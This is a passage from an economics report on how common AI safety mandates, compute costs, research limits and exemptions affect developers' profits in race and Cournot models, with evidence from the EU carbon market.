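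These gains differ from the strategic effect because a developer could get them on its own. If safety work costs $10 million and prevents an expected $15 million in damages, the developer can expect to gain $5 million whatever its rivals do. The main objection to the Porter hypothesis is that a profit-seeking company shouldn't need a law to make it take such an opportunity. But managers may have overlooked the opportunity, or customers may not believe a safety claim until an independent auditor has checked it.

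A safety feature that is profitable for one developer may also stop being profitable when every developer has to offer it. Suppose four developers each have revenue of 25, and a feature that costs 1 would bring the only developer offering it another 3 in revenue, all from its rivals' customers. Once all four offer the feature, each has revenue of 25 again but has spent 1. Developers as a group gain from higher demand only if the feature leads customers to spend more on AI than they otherwise would.

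Gan notes that legitimate AI safety research can also advance a model's capabilities, so a developer may recover some of what a mandate makes it spend. Mandatory safety work could therefore also speed up the race.

Savings of this kind reduce the direct effect of a mandate, but they can also weaken its strategic effect. In the race where development damages every developer, a mandate that raised unit cost from 1 to 1.25 increased each developer's payoff from 1.14 to 2.08, because all of them cut back. Suppose the required work also saved each developer 0.25 per unit of effort in legal claims over its own products, but did not reduce the shared damage. The net cost of a unit of effort would still be 1, so no developer would cut back, and each would earn 1.14 instead of the 2.08 it would earn if the safety work produced no savings.

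## What do models of AI races find when safety is required of everyone?

The contests in the earlier sections can describe any race for a prize. Economists and computer scientists have also built models specifically for AI development, in which developers divide computing power between speed and safety, react to each other's progress or sell their AI models to other companies. Most of these researchers studied what makes development safer, so they report the risk of disaster but rarely the developers' profits. But every model has to define what a developer earns, so one can usually work out how a common rule would affect profits.

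### More expensive computing power

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies what happens when computing power becomes more expensive for every developer. In its model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of total performance. The winner collects a prize unless a developer causes a disaster, in which case there is no prize and every developer suffers a loss.

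Better performance can make a model harder to keep safe. Let θ be the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1%. Suppose two developers are identical, and each one's safety and performance grow with the square root of the computing power used for them. A higher price for computing power then makes a disaster less likely exactly when θ is greater than 1. In that case, both developers cut their safety work as well as their performance work, but the lower performance helps safety more than the reduction in safety work harms it.

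Jensen and colleagues give results for safety but not for profits. Their equilibrium conditions imply that safety and profits move together in this example if θ is below 4. When θ is 1, a higher price for computing power changes neither, as in the fixed-prize contest. Suppose θ is 1.5, a disaster costs each developer as much as the prize is worth, and the chance of avoiding a disaster is 85.2%. If computing power becomes 25% more expensive, that chance rises to 85.4%, and each developer's payoff rises from 19.6% to 19.9% of the prize. When θ is below 1, the same price increase lowers both.

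Raising the price of chips does little for safety partly because safety work uses chips too, so it also becomes more expensive. A rule that required safety work instead of taxing chips would avoid this problem.

### A race that nobody expects to profit from

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, assume that each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety, so more safety means less speed. A firm that favours speed is more likely to be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. But it also raises the risk of "doom", which would harm every firm.

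The more firms there are, the larger the share of its resources each devotes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. A made-up example shows why a firm might do this. Four firms compete for a prize of 100, and there is a 60% chance of a disaster in which every firm loses 100, whether or not it took part. Each firm has a one-in-four chance of winning if there is no disaster, so it expects to lose 50. If it dropped out and the risk fell to 55%, it would expect to lose 55, so it stays in. If a rule made all four firms shift enough resources to safety to cut the risk to 10%, each would expect to gain 12.5.

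UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, says that credible commitments to slower, safer development can leave every firm better off. If one firm convinces its rivals that it will be cautious, they slow down too. Bueno de Mesquita makes a weaker claim about common rules, saying that firms may support them because they reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

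Taking resources away from firms has a different effect from telling them how to divide their resources. In the model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on its safety depends on whether the number of firms is below or above the critical number. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, so a mandate that made firms spend much of their budgets on paperwork could make AGI more dangerous.

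*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by treating an AI project as an investment that a firm can make now or later. Under some conditions, which the paper calls the "suicide region", competition forces firms to invest as quickly as possible even though they expect a loss. The paper proposes well-designed liability as a deterrent. It argues that the same failures could cause both limited and existential accidents, so making developers pay for the limited ones would give them a reason to prevent both. Verifying developers' research would slow the race during development but make its final stage less stable.

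### What three labs would gain by slowing down

Gan builds a numerical model of a race between three labs during the takeoff period, which runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research. A faster lab is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. Each lab also has a business worth a third of the prize, which it keeps whether it wins or loses. A catastrophe at any lab leaves all three with nothing.

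Gan reports how fast the labs go and how much risk they run, but not their payoffs. The last column of the table shows payoffs calculated from the model's payoff formula, with a racing lab's payoff set to 1.

| Arrangement | Research share | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe | Payoff per lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 1.0 |
| One lab slows down alone | 0.06% (rivals 35%) | 69 months (rivals 20) | 57% | 0.8 (rivals 2.1) |
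| Every lab spends 25% on safety | 75% | 16 months | 54% | 1.9 |
| Common limit on research, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% | 2.1 |
| Common limit on research, no cap on the delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% | 3.3 |

A lab that slows down alone almost certainly loses the prize, so its payoff falls by about a fifth even though the risk of catastrophe also falls. Its rivals' payoffs more than double. When a rule slows all three labs equally, each keeps its one-in-three chance of winning, and its payoff more than triples. The pattern is the same as for the two developers in the first section, except that safety here takes time instead of money.

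The required safety share also raises payoffs, but the figure of 1.9 makes the rule look better than it is, because it leaves out the customer revenue that the labs give up to speed up their research.

These gains depend heavily on the assumed danger. The 75% risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. When Gan fits the model to a 25% risk instead, the best common limit lengthens takeoff to about 48 months and raises each lab's payoff by only 19%. Labs gain from the limit as long as each month of delay loses them less than about 2.6% of the value at stake in the 75% case, or 0.8% in the 25% case. At the model's interest rate of 3% a year, they lose 0.25% a month. At 10% a year, they lose about 0.8% a month, which would cancel the gain in the 25% case.

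For a common limit on speed to raise labs' payoffs, slower development also has to be safer. In the model, labs that take longer learn more about safety, but they also spend more time exposed to the dangers of their existing systems. If they learned nothing from the extra time, a delay would increase the risk, and the limit would lower every lab's payoff.

### Why the labs race

To find out what drives the race, Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) for a lab to accept it. Under a rule that applies to every lab, a reduction of 0.25% is enough, because the month costs the labs only interest. A racing lab would need a reduction of 8.3%. Interest accounts for 0.25 points of that, and another 0.5 points arise because the lab bears only a third of the hazard it adds. The remaining 7.5 points arise because the delay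 lowers the lab's odds of winning.

The labs as a group gain nothing from those 7.5 points, because one of them wins the prize no matter how fast they go. A common rule can therefore slow them down a lot without reducing their profits much.

The contest's share of the extra risk depends largely on Gan's assumption that racing labs devote half their computing power to research. Gan sets the importance of a lead to match this figure. The share also depends on the order of the calculation. If labs stopped competing for the prize but still ignored most of the hazard they caused, 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common limit would disappear. If they first took full account of the hazard from their own research, ending the contest would then remove only 39% of the difference. With a risk of 25%, the two figures are 69% and 20%.

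More competitors make the race faster. Two labs would use 11% of their computing power for research and run a 53% risk, while four would use 95% and run an 81% risk. Publishing every research finding immediately would slow labs to the same pace as the common limit, because no lab could get ahead. If labs already did this, a mandate to slow down would have no further effect.

The White House accord and the European and American laws described earlier leave the incentive to race in place, because none of them limits how much research a developer may do.

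### When firms hold back without a law

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-maximising firms would voluntarily slow down. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop its AI, from not at all to full speed. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of safety research, advances at a steady pace that the firms can't influence. Once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster, each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. Development has no direct cost, so a firm saves no money by slowing down.

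The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing exactly as fast as the threshold. If they start level with each other at the threshold, both earn more by pacing when

effective hazard > (1 − g)(α − β)

The effective hazard is the constant disaster rate that would make racing as valuable as it actually is. The threshold moves at a fraction g of full speed. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate β. The right-hand side is therefore the profit growth that both firms give up by pacing.

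The table uses the values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, in which α is 2, β is 1, g is one half and the discount rate is 3. The units of time are arbitrary, and profits are in multiples of what a firm earns per unit of time at the start.

| Effective hazard | Profit if both race | Profit if both pace | Equilibrium without a rule | Effect of a rule that makes both pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
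| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.40 | Racing | Profits fall by 10% |
| 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.40 | Racing or pacing | Profits rise by 16% if the firms were racing |
| 1.50 | 0.29 | 0.40 | Pacing | None |

A common rule raises profits only in the middle row. When the hazard is low, the firms lose more from slower growth than they gain from safety. When the hazard is high, they can hold back without a rule, because even a firm whose rival always raced would gain by slowing down for a while.

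In the middle row, both firms might race even though both would prefer to pace. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of a firm with a small lead whose rival will race whatever happens. The leader would earn 0.340 if it slowed down until the rival caught up, and 0.345 if it raced at once. A law could move both firms to the better equilibrium, and once each expected the other to comply, neither would gain by breaking it. The law would need little enforcement as long as the firms could see each other's progress.

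But developers often have more capable models in-house than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival reacts. If the hazard above the threshold is constant at 0.9, their formula implies that pacing holds only when the delay is at most 0.61 units of time. By the time its rival's response reached the market, a firm that cheated under a delay of that length would be earning 84% more than if it had kept pace.

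Transparency laws could therefore raise profits for a reason unrelated to their cost. If developers could see sooner what their rivals had built, they might continue to show restraint in cases where secrecy would have led them to abandon it. Current laws provide only some of this visibility. For example, New York's quarterly summaries of risks from internal use go to the state, not to other developers. Even full visibility doesn't make pacing an equilibrium when the hazard is low.

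### Rules for companies that share revenue

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study two companies that share revenue rather than compete directly. A developer creates a general-purpose model, and a specialist can then improve it and adapt it for a particular use, such as medical screening. They split the revenue from the finished product in proportions agreed beforehand. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.

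The table shows a simple version of their model. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies split the revenue equally. Each company receives an amount equal to the product's final level of safety and pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds.

| Rule | Safety added by developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
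| Specialist must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Developer must reach 1, specialist 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without a rule, each company does too little safety work, because it pays the whole cost of its own work but gets only half the extra revenue. Setting a minimum of 0.9 for the specialist alone makes the product less safe, even though the product is already safer than that without a rule. The developer can count on the specialist to reach 0.9, so it stops doing any safety work. The developer then earns more, and the specialist loses nearly all its profit. When the rule sets a suitable minimum for both companies, neither can leave the work to the other, and both earn a third more than without a rule.

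Laufer and colleagues find the same effects when the companies choose performance as well as safety. In their example with three specialists, a rule that applies only to the specialists makes two of the three products less safe.

Both companies gain here because each one's safety work brings the other revenue. If one of two competing developers made its model safer and customers noticed, the other would instead lose sales. The result supports coordinated rules along the supply chain, but it doesn't show that a mandate would raise rival developers' profits.

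*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) adds competition among the companies that buy the AI model. One developer supplies several firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots, which compete in a Cournot market. The paper covers everyday errors, such as bad legal advice, and leaves out catastrophes. These errors cost the firms money, and both the firms and the developer can reduce them with extra training. Demand is linear, so a cost that rises equally for every firm lowers their profits, as Seade's condition implies.

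The firms generally do more safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm whose chatbot makes fewer errors has lower costs and takes customers from the others, and much of its gain is their loss. The developer may do too little, because it recovers only part of the benefit through its fees. Suppose it charges a subscription, has the same bargaining power as its customers, and must quadruple its training data to make the data twice as useful to them. If the firms also do some training themselves, Tsoy's formulas imply that the developer collects only a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry.

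Tsoy concludes that audits and fines raise safety but reduce the profits from using AI. In the analysis of minimum standards, however, a moderate standard for the developer can raise the industry's combined profit. In the subscription example, requiring up to four times as much safety data has this effect. The developer still loses, because it had already chosen the most profitable amount for itself, but the firms that buy its model gain more than it loses. Like Seade's monopolist, the developer has no rivals whose restraint could make up for its costs.

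Higher industry profit also doesn't necessarily mean higher welfare. The paper's main measure of welfare adds the benefit to customers but leaves out the harm accidents do to them. A standard could therefore be too strict for the industry but still worthwhile for the public.

### A race between people

All these models assume that developers calculate their best response to costs and rivals. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. Participants played in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Safe development moved them forward one step. Unsafe development moved them forward one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff, but it increased their risk of a setback if they won or tied. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20%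 chance of ending after every further round.

The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who always chose unsafe development faced the full risk, and one who did so half the time faced half of it. People didn't play significantly more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, although the researchers had predicted they would. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either.

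The opponent's last move mattered more. Across 2,888 decisions by 338 people, participants were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. For players who were level with their opponent and had last played safely, the odds of an unsafe choice were almost twice as high after an unsafe move by the opponent. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks than those who were ahead. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would have to confirm them.

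If developers behaved like the participants, raising the penalty for unsafe work might change little, while a rule that made everyone start safely could have a lasting effect, though the experiment didn't include such a rule. The setback hit only the player who took the risk, so participants had no shared hazard to reduce. Companies with lawyers and financial models may respond to a threefold fine more carefully than people do in a short game.

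### What decides whether developers gain

In models of rival developers, a limit on speed raises profits when the reduced danger to the developers' own income is worth more to them than the delay costs. Gan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's model differ mainly in how they count the cost of delay. In Gan's model, the prize loses only interest by arriving later, so even a delay of more than four years costs developers little. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, profits grow with capability, so every month of restraint also gives up growth, and a rule that makes developers safer can still lower their profits. If better models cause much of the recent fast growth in AI revenue, Fudenberg and Koh's assumption is more realistic.

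The danger also has to threaten the developers themselves, as in the earlier contests. A disaster ends every firm's profits in both models and harms every firm in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. But in Tsoy's model, the developer doesn't pay for accidents directly and gains from safety only through its fees.

Finally, the rule has to restrict what the developers compete on and bind all of them. The large gains in Gan's model come from a limit on research that holds every lab to the same pace. An audit doesn't set such a limit if labs can still do research as fast as they like. If a limit doesn't cover a strong competitor, the other labs are in the same position as a lab that slows down alone.

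## Which developers gain and which lose when they differ?

In most of the models so far, developers are identical, so a common cost either helps or hurts them all. When firms differ in size, the same cost can help the small ones and hurt the largest. Developers also differ in what a rule costs them, and some competitors don't have to follow it.

### When every firm pays the same extra cost per unit

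When the n firms in a Cournot market have different unit costs, those with lower costs sell more. A firm's market share s is its output q divided by total output. Each firm still expands output until P + qP′ equals its own unit cost. Adding these conditions across firms shows that total output and the price depend only on the average unit cost. The pass-through rate k is therefore n/(n + 1 − E), as it was for identical firms.

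When unit cost rises slightly for every firm, each firm's margin (price minus unit cost) changes by k − 1 per unit of extra cost, so the firm gains q(k − 1) on its existing sales q.

Its output changes too. In equilibrium, output equals the margin divided by −P′, the steepness of the demand curve. The change in the margin adds (k − 1)/(−P′) to output, and the change in steepness subtracts sEk/(−P′). Each unit of output is worth the margin, −qP′, so the change in output adds q(k − 1 − sEk) to profit. The two parts sum to

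change in profit per unit of extra cost = q[2(E − 1) − nEs]/(n + 1 − E)

A firm therefore gains only if

s < 2(E − 1)/(nE)

For identical firms, s is 1/n and the rule reduces to Seade's condition that E must exceed 2. *Effects of Cost Changes on Oligopolists' Profits* (Kimmel, 1992) also finds that whether a firm gains or loses depends on whether its market share exceeds a threshold. For a cost increase, that threshold depends only on the number of firms and E, as it does here. *Emissions Trading with Profit-Neutral Permit Allocations* (Hepburn, Quah and Ritz, 2012) derives a more general formula for each firm's profit, which reduces to the same rule when unit costs are constant and rise equally.

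The table gives the largest market share at which a firm still gains.

| Curvature, E | 3 firms | 5 firms | 10 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 22% | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | 33% | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 44% | 27% | 13% |
| Highest stable value (n + 1) | 50% | 33% | 18% |

With three firms and an E of 3, all of them gain only if none has more than 44% of the market. The last row gives a limit that holds for any demand curve. In a stable market with three firms, a firm with more than half the sales always loses from a small common cost.

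In the first row, where E is 1.5, three identical firms would all lose, but if the firms differ, a firm with less than 22% of the market gains.

### Why the largest firm loses

The next table is for the earlier market with a price elasticity of 0.5, where E is 3. One firm has a unit cost of 0.2, and the other two each have a unit cost of 1.4. A mandate adds 0.2 to each firm's unit cost.

| Firm | Market share | Output | Profit |
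|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 47% → 44% | 26.9 → 23.4 | 75.4 → 75.0 |
| Each smaller firm | 27% → 28% | 15.4 → 14.6 | 24.6 → 29.3 |

The price rises from 3.0 to 3.6, and every firm earns an extra 0.4 on each unit it sells. But the demand curve gets steeper as output falls, so selling one more unit now lowers the price by more. This affects the leader most because it sells the most units at that lower price. The leader cuts its output by 13% and accounts for most of the total reduction. Its smaller rivals cut theirs by only 5% but get most of the benefit.

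Seade claimed that every firm gains when E is above his threshold of 2, even if the firms differ in size. This example contradicts him, because E is 3 and the leader loses. His calculation has every Cournot firm changing its output by the same amount, which is wrong when the demand curve is curved and the firms differ in size.

The industry can gain even if its leader loses. Summed across firms, the formula implies that total profit rises when the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares, is below the same threshold, 2(E − 1)/(nE). The index equals 1/n when all n firms are the same size. Du puts the AI market's index at 2,086 on a scale of 10,000, or about 0.21. If five Cournot firms made up that market, E would have to exceed about 2.1 for a small common cost to raise their total profit. With ten firms, no stable value of E would be enough, because an index that high means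 that a few of the ten make most of the sales.

A government could compensate the leader. Emissions trading schemes often give companies free permits based on their past emissions, which leaves them with the same incentive to cut emissions as if they had bought the permits. If the extra 0.2 in the example were a fee, returning about a tenth of the leader's payments would restore its profit, as long as the refund didn't depend on current output. Hepburn and colleagues warn that compensating every firm in the same proportion will almost inevitably give some too much and others too little. In the example, a 10% refund for every firm would also go to two that had already gained.

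Size has a similar effect in a race for a fixed prize. Suppose three developers compete for a prize of 100, and their costs per unit of effort are 0.8, 1 and 1.2. A safety law that adds 0.25 to each cost lowers the most efficient developer's profit from 21.8 to 19.4 and raises the least efficient one's from 4.0 to 5.1, because the same sum is a smaller percentage of a higher cost. The middle developer still earns 11.1. If the law instead required 25 cents of safety work for every dollar spent on development, all three costs would rise by the same percentage and no developer's profit would change.

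### When the smallest firm loses most

Small firms fare worse when the demand curve is straight or the cost is a fixed sum. The table compares an extra cost of 10 per unit with a fixed sum of 160 for three firms that have unit costs of 0, 10 and 20 and face the demand curve P = 100 − Q.

| Firm's unit cost | No mandate | Extra 10 per unit | Fixed 160, all stay | Fixed 160, smallest leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
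| 0 | 1,056 | 900 | 896 | 1,184 |
| 10 | 506 | 400 | 346 | 551 |
| 20 | 156 | 100 | −4 | 0 |

The extra cost per unit lowers the largest firm's profit by 15% and the smallest firm's by 36%. The largest firm's market share rises from 48% to 50%. Hepburn and colleagues show more generally that when every firm's unit cost rises equally, firms with an above-average market share gain share if E is below 1 and lose it if E is above 1.

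Jurgan (2009), in *Cost Variations in a Differentiated Good Oligopoly*, finds that every firm also loses profit when they sell different products and demand is linear. So the small firms' advantage in the earlier example came from the curvature of demand.

A fixed charge favours larger firms more strongly. The charge of 160 is 15% of the largest firm's profit but more than the smallest firm's profit. If the smallest firm leaves the market, both others earn more than they did before the mandate, and the largest gains most.

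### Raising rivals' costs

A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) based a theory of anticompetitive conduct on this idea. They compare raising rivals' costs with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive out a competitor and hopes to recover the money later. A company that raises its rivals' costs doesn't need to lose money first or drive anyone out. Rivals with higher costs cut their output at once, so the company can raise its price or sell more.

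Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors, each of which takes the price as given. The dominant firm profits from a cost-raising measure if, at its original output,

rise in the price it can charge > rise in its own average cost

If the measure doesn't affect demand, the price rise on the left is

rise in the fringe's marginal cost / [1 + d/((1 − s)f)]

where s is the dominant firm's market share, d is the price elasticity of demand, and f is the percentage by which the fringe increases its supply when the price rises by 1%.

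Suppose the dominant firm has 60% of the market, d is 0.5 and f is 2. A rule that adds $1 to the fringe's marginal cost lets the dominant firm charge about 62 cents more for the same output. The firm gains if the rule adds less than that to its own average cost. If customers are more sensitive to price, with d at 2, the limit falls to 29 cents.

A rule that applies equally to every firm can still have this effect. Salop and Scheffman cite Oliver Williamson's analysis of the *Pennington* antitrust case, in which an industry-wide wage contract in American coal mining raised costs more for small producers, which relied heavily on labour, than for large mechanised ones. Salop and Scheffman also list product standards and other government regulations as possible ways to raise rivals' costs.

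Under the same theory, a rule can help every firm. Salop and Scheffman (1986), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, show that the fringe's profits can also rise if its marginal cost rises enough relative to its average cost. They suggest that raising costs in this way could be better described as "collusive" than predatory.

Frontier AI has several large developers, so a Cournot model may describe it better than a model with one dominant firm. With linear demand, the formula by Hepburn and colleagues implies that a firm with two rivals gains if its unit cost rises by less than two thirds of their average increase. In the market where three identical firms each earned 506, a rule that cost one firm 5 per unit and the others 10 would raise the first firm's profit to 564 and lower the others' to 352. The first firm would prefer that rule to no rule, though it would prefer even more a rule that cost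 it nothing.

AI safety rules can cost some developers more than others. A company that already tests its models and publishes the results has little more to do to comply. If compliance costs every developer $25 million a year, that is 5% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual sales and about 0.1% for one with $20 billion.

The effect of a safety rule also depends on how a developer releases its models. If a law required developers to monitor how people use their models or to withdraw a dangerous one, a company that runs its models on its own servers could comply. A developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, has no control over the copies after release, so for that developer the law would work more like a ban than a cost.

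### Whom the AI laws cover

Whether the laws cover a developer depends mainly on its revenue and on the computing power used to train its model, counted in arithmetic operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate models trained with fewer. The Act sets no minimum revenue, so a start-up that trains a model above the threshold has the same basic duties as Google.

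California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Every developer above that threshold must publish a transparency report with each new model and report serious incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including affiliates' revenue, must also publish a safety framework. New York adopted the same two thresholds when it brought the RAISE Act into line with California's law. Illinois also exempts smaller developers.

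If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, 10^25 operations cost roughly $14 million and 10^26 roughly $140 million. Most university laboratories and most start-ups that build products on other companies' models are therefore far below both thresholds. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta exceed the thresholds for both computing power and revenue.

Some serious competitors can also be exempt. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that its V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. A revenue limit exempts well-funded companies with little revenue. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised billions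 of dollars before it had a product. In California, such a company could train a model of any size without having to publish a safety framework.

The revenue limit can also discourage growth. If crossing $500 million adds $25 million a year in costs, and a company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales, it needs $625 million in sales to make as much profit as it did just below the limit. A company growing as fast as the leading AI developers would pass through that range in a few months, but a slower one might have reason to stay below the limit.

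### A rival outside the rule

An exemption for a small competitor can cancel the gain that larger firms would otherwise get from a common cost. In the market with an elasticity of 0.5, suppose two large firms each have a unit cost of 0.5 and a small one has a unit cost of 2. A mandate again adds 0.2.

| Who pays | Profit of each large firm | Small firm's output | Small firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
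| Nobody | 60.1 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| All three firms | 61.6 | 10.2 | 14.3 |
| Only the two large firms | 58.1 | 11.2 | 15.6 |

When all three firms pay the safety cost, each large firm's profit rises by about 2%. When the small firm is exempt, it expands by 16%, which keeps the price down, and each large firm's profit falls by 3%. The small firm gains in both cases.

If the exempt firm couldn't get more chips and could produce only its original 9.6 units, each large firm's profit would rise to 64.1, even more than when all three pay the safety cost. An exempt competitor therefore does much less harm to the others when it can't expand.

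Exemptions hurt the developers that aren't exempt even more in a race. In the earlier race for a fixed prize with damage to every developer, a 25% increase in the cost of effort raised each developer's payoff from 1.14 to 2.08. If one of the four developers is exempt from the increase, it puts in 23% more effort and its payoff rises to 9.17. The other three developers' payoffs fall slightly below zero, leaving them worse off than with no mandate.

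An exempt rival also takes more sales from the other firms when its product is more similar to theirs. In Jurgan's model with three firms and identical products, a small cost increase reduces each affected firm's output twice as much when one firm is exempt as when none is. If a rival's sales lower a firm's price only half as much as the firm's own sales do, the exemption makes the reduction only a third larger.

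Demirer and colleagues found that many customers pay far more for closed models, so open-weight models are only partial substitutes for them. But open-weight models can gain customers quickly because any company with chips can run them. A chip shortage at their developer doesn't limit their use elsewhere.

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. A mandate that adds 1 or 2% to costs wouldn't close that gap. A six-month delay imposed only on American developers would close most of it, and their customers could then switch to a Chinese model without giving up much quality.

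A Chinese developer that sells in Europe has the same legal duties there as an American one. Those duties are harder to enforce when a developer has published its weights and has no European office or revenue. The Commission could fine it, but it couldn't easily stop people from using copies they had already downloaded.

### Do safety rules protect the largest developers?

Critics of AI regulation often argue that safety rules entrench incumbents, because large companies can afford lawyers and auditors that start-ups can't. Fixed costs do weigh more on small firms, and Salop and Scheffman explain how a dominant company could profit from them. Concentration among suppliers of website technology rose after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect, which is some evidence for the critics' view. The evidence from AI is weaker, because the start-up costs that Fortune described came from rules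 on hiring tools, which apply to companies far too small to train a frontier model.

Supporters of the safety laws reply that the thresholds spare small firms. This is true for most start-ups, which don't train models large enough for the laws to cover. If the rules raise the price of the leading models, a small developer exempt from the rules can also win customers, like the exempt firm in the table.

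The answer is less convincing for a developer that has just passed $500 million in revenue. It has to meet the same duties as companies with forty times its sales. In Europe, it may have to meet them well before it reaches that revenue, since the law has no revenue threshold. If mandates entrench the largest developers, mid-sized challengers like this one are the most likely to suffer.

For now, compliance is a small part of what keeps challengers out. If Alexander's estimate is roughly right, a challenger that could pay to train a frontier model could probably pay the extra 1 or 2% to comply with safety rules. Compliance would become a bigger barrier if a law required a licence or a long approval process before training, because a challenger would have to pay its staff and investors while it waited, with no revenue from an older model.

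## What happened to profits when other industries faced common costs or restraints?

The gains described so far are mostly predictions from models. Governments have imposed common costs or restraints on real industries, and economists have used share prices and company data to find out who gained. None of these industries is exactly like an AI race, but each case shows at least one of the models' mechanisms in practice.

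### The European carbon market

The EU Emissions Trading System began in 2005. It requires power stations and factories in more than a dozen industries to hand in one permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Companies can trade the permits, so the permit price acts as a common cost on every tonne. In the first years, governments gave companies most of the permits they needed for free.

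On 25 April 2006, reports began to leak that countries had emitted less than traders expected, and the price of a carbon permit fell from €28 to €14 in three days. The value of a year's permits fell by €28 billion, according to the published version of *Profiting from Regulation* (2013). In the 2011 working paper of the same name, Bushnell, Chong and Mansur used the crash to find out how the carbon price had affected profits. If it had reduced them, the companies' shares should have risen when the price halved.

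They used an event study, which compares a share's return over a few days with the return expected from the movement of the whole market. The study covered 552 large European companies over 26–28 April. Relative to the market, shares fell by 3.2% in oil extraction, 3.1% in basic metals, and 1.7% in electricity and gas. Shares in chemicals, paper, and the group of industries that includes cement and glass showed no significant change.

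So investors seem to have believed that several of the most polluting industries earned more when carbon was expensive. There are two quite different reasons why they might. Bushnell and colleagues separate them by dividing the effect of a higher permit price on a firm's profit into three parts:

- the extra revenue the firm earns because its rivals cut output, which raises the product's price
- the net effect of more expensive inputs, such as electricity
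- the number of permits the firm holds minus the number it needs

The first part is the strategic effect described in the earlier sections. The last part is a cost for a firm that has to buy its permits, but a gain for a firm that received more than it needs.

A made-up example shows how the two reasons for a gain differ. Suppose coal-fired stations set the price of electricity, emit one tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, and pass on the full permit price. The table shows how much each station gains from the carbon price if output doesn't change.

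| Station | Free permits | Gain per MWh at €28 | Gain per MWh at €14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | None | €28.00 | €14.00 |
| Coal | None | €0 | €0 |
| Coal | For 90% of emissions | €25.20 | €12.60 |

The nuclear station emits nothing, so its whole gain comes from the higher price of electricity. The coal station gains only if it gets free permits, because its customers then pay it for a cost that it mostly doesn't bear. Both lose when the permit price halves.

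The share prices of real power companies roughly followed this pattern.

| Company | Tonnes of CO₂ per MWh | Share return relative to the market |
|---|---|---|
| Fortum | 0.21 | −8.8% |
| Verbund | 0.25 | −8.6% |
| British Energy | 0.11 | −7.1% |
| EDF | 0.10 | −5.0% |
| RWE | 0.91 | −4.5% |
| Drax | 1.05 | −1.9% |
| Iberdrola | 0.35 | +1.5% |
| Public Power | 0.98 | +5.2% |

The largest share price falls were among companies that rely on nuclear or hydroelectric power. Cheaper permits saved them little because they had few emissions to pay for, but the price of French and German electricity for later delivery had fallen by about 10% by 3 May. Shares in companies that only run transmission networks, such as National Grid, hardly moved. Iberdrola's shares rose even though its emissions are fairly low. A single company's shares can move by a few percent in three days for reasons of its own,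 so the pattern across companies matters more than any one row.

The evidence on free permits is harder to interpret. Bushnell and colleagues matched 124 companies to official records of their emissions and permits. If investors had priced in each company's spare permits, its market value should have fallen by about €42 for every spare permit it had per year, because the permit price fell by €14 and the permits covered three years. The estimated fall was only €1.11, and the researchers could rule out €42. Investors may not have known which companies had spare permits, since the EU didn't release the final figures until 15 May.

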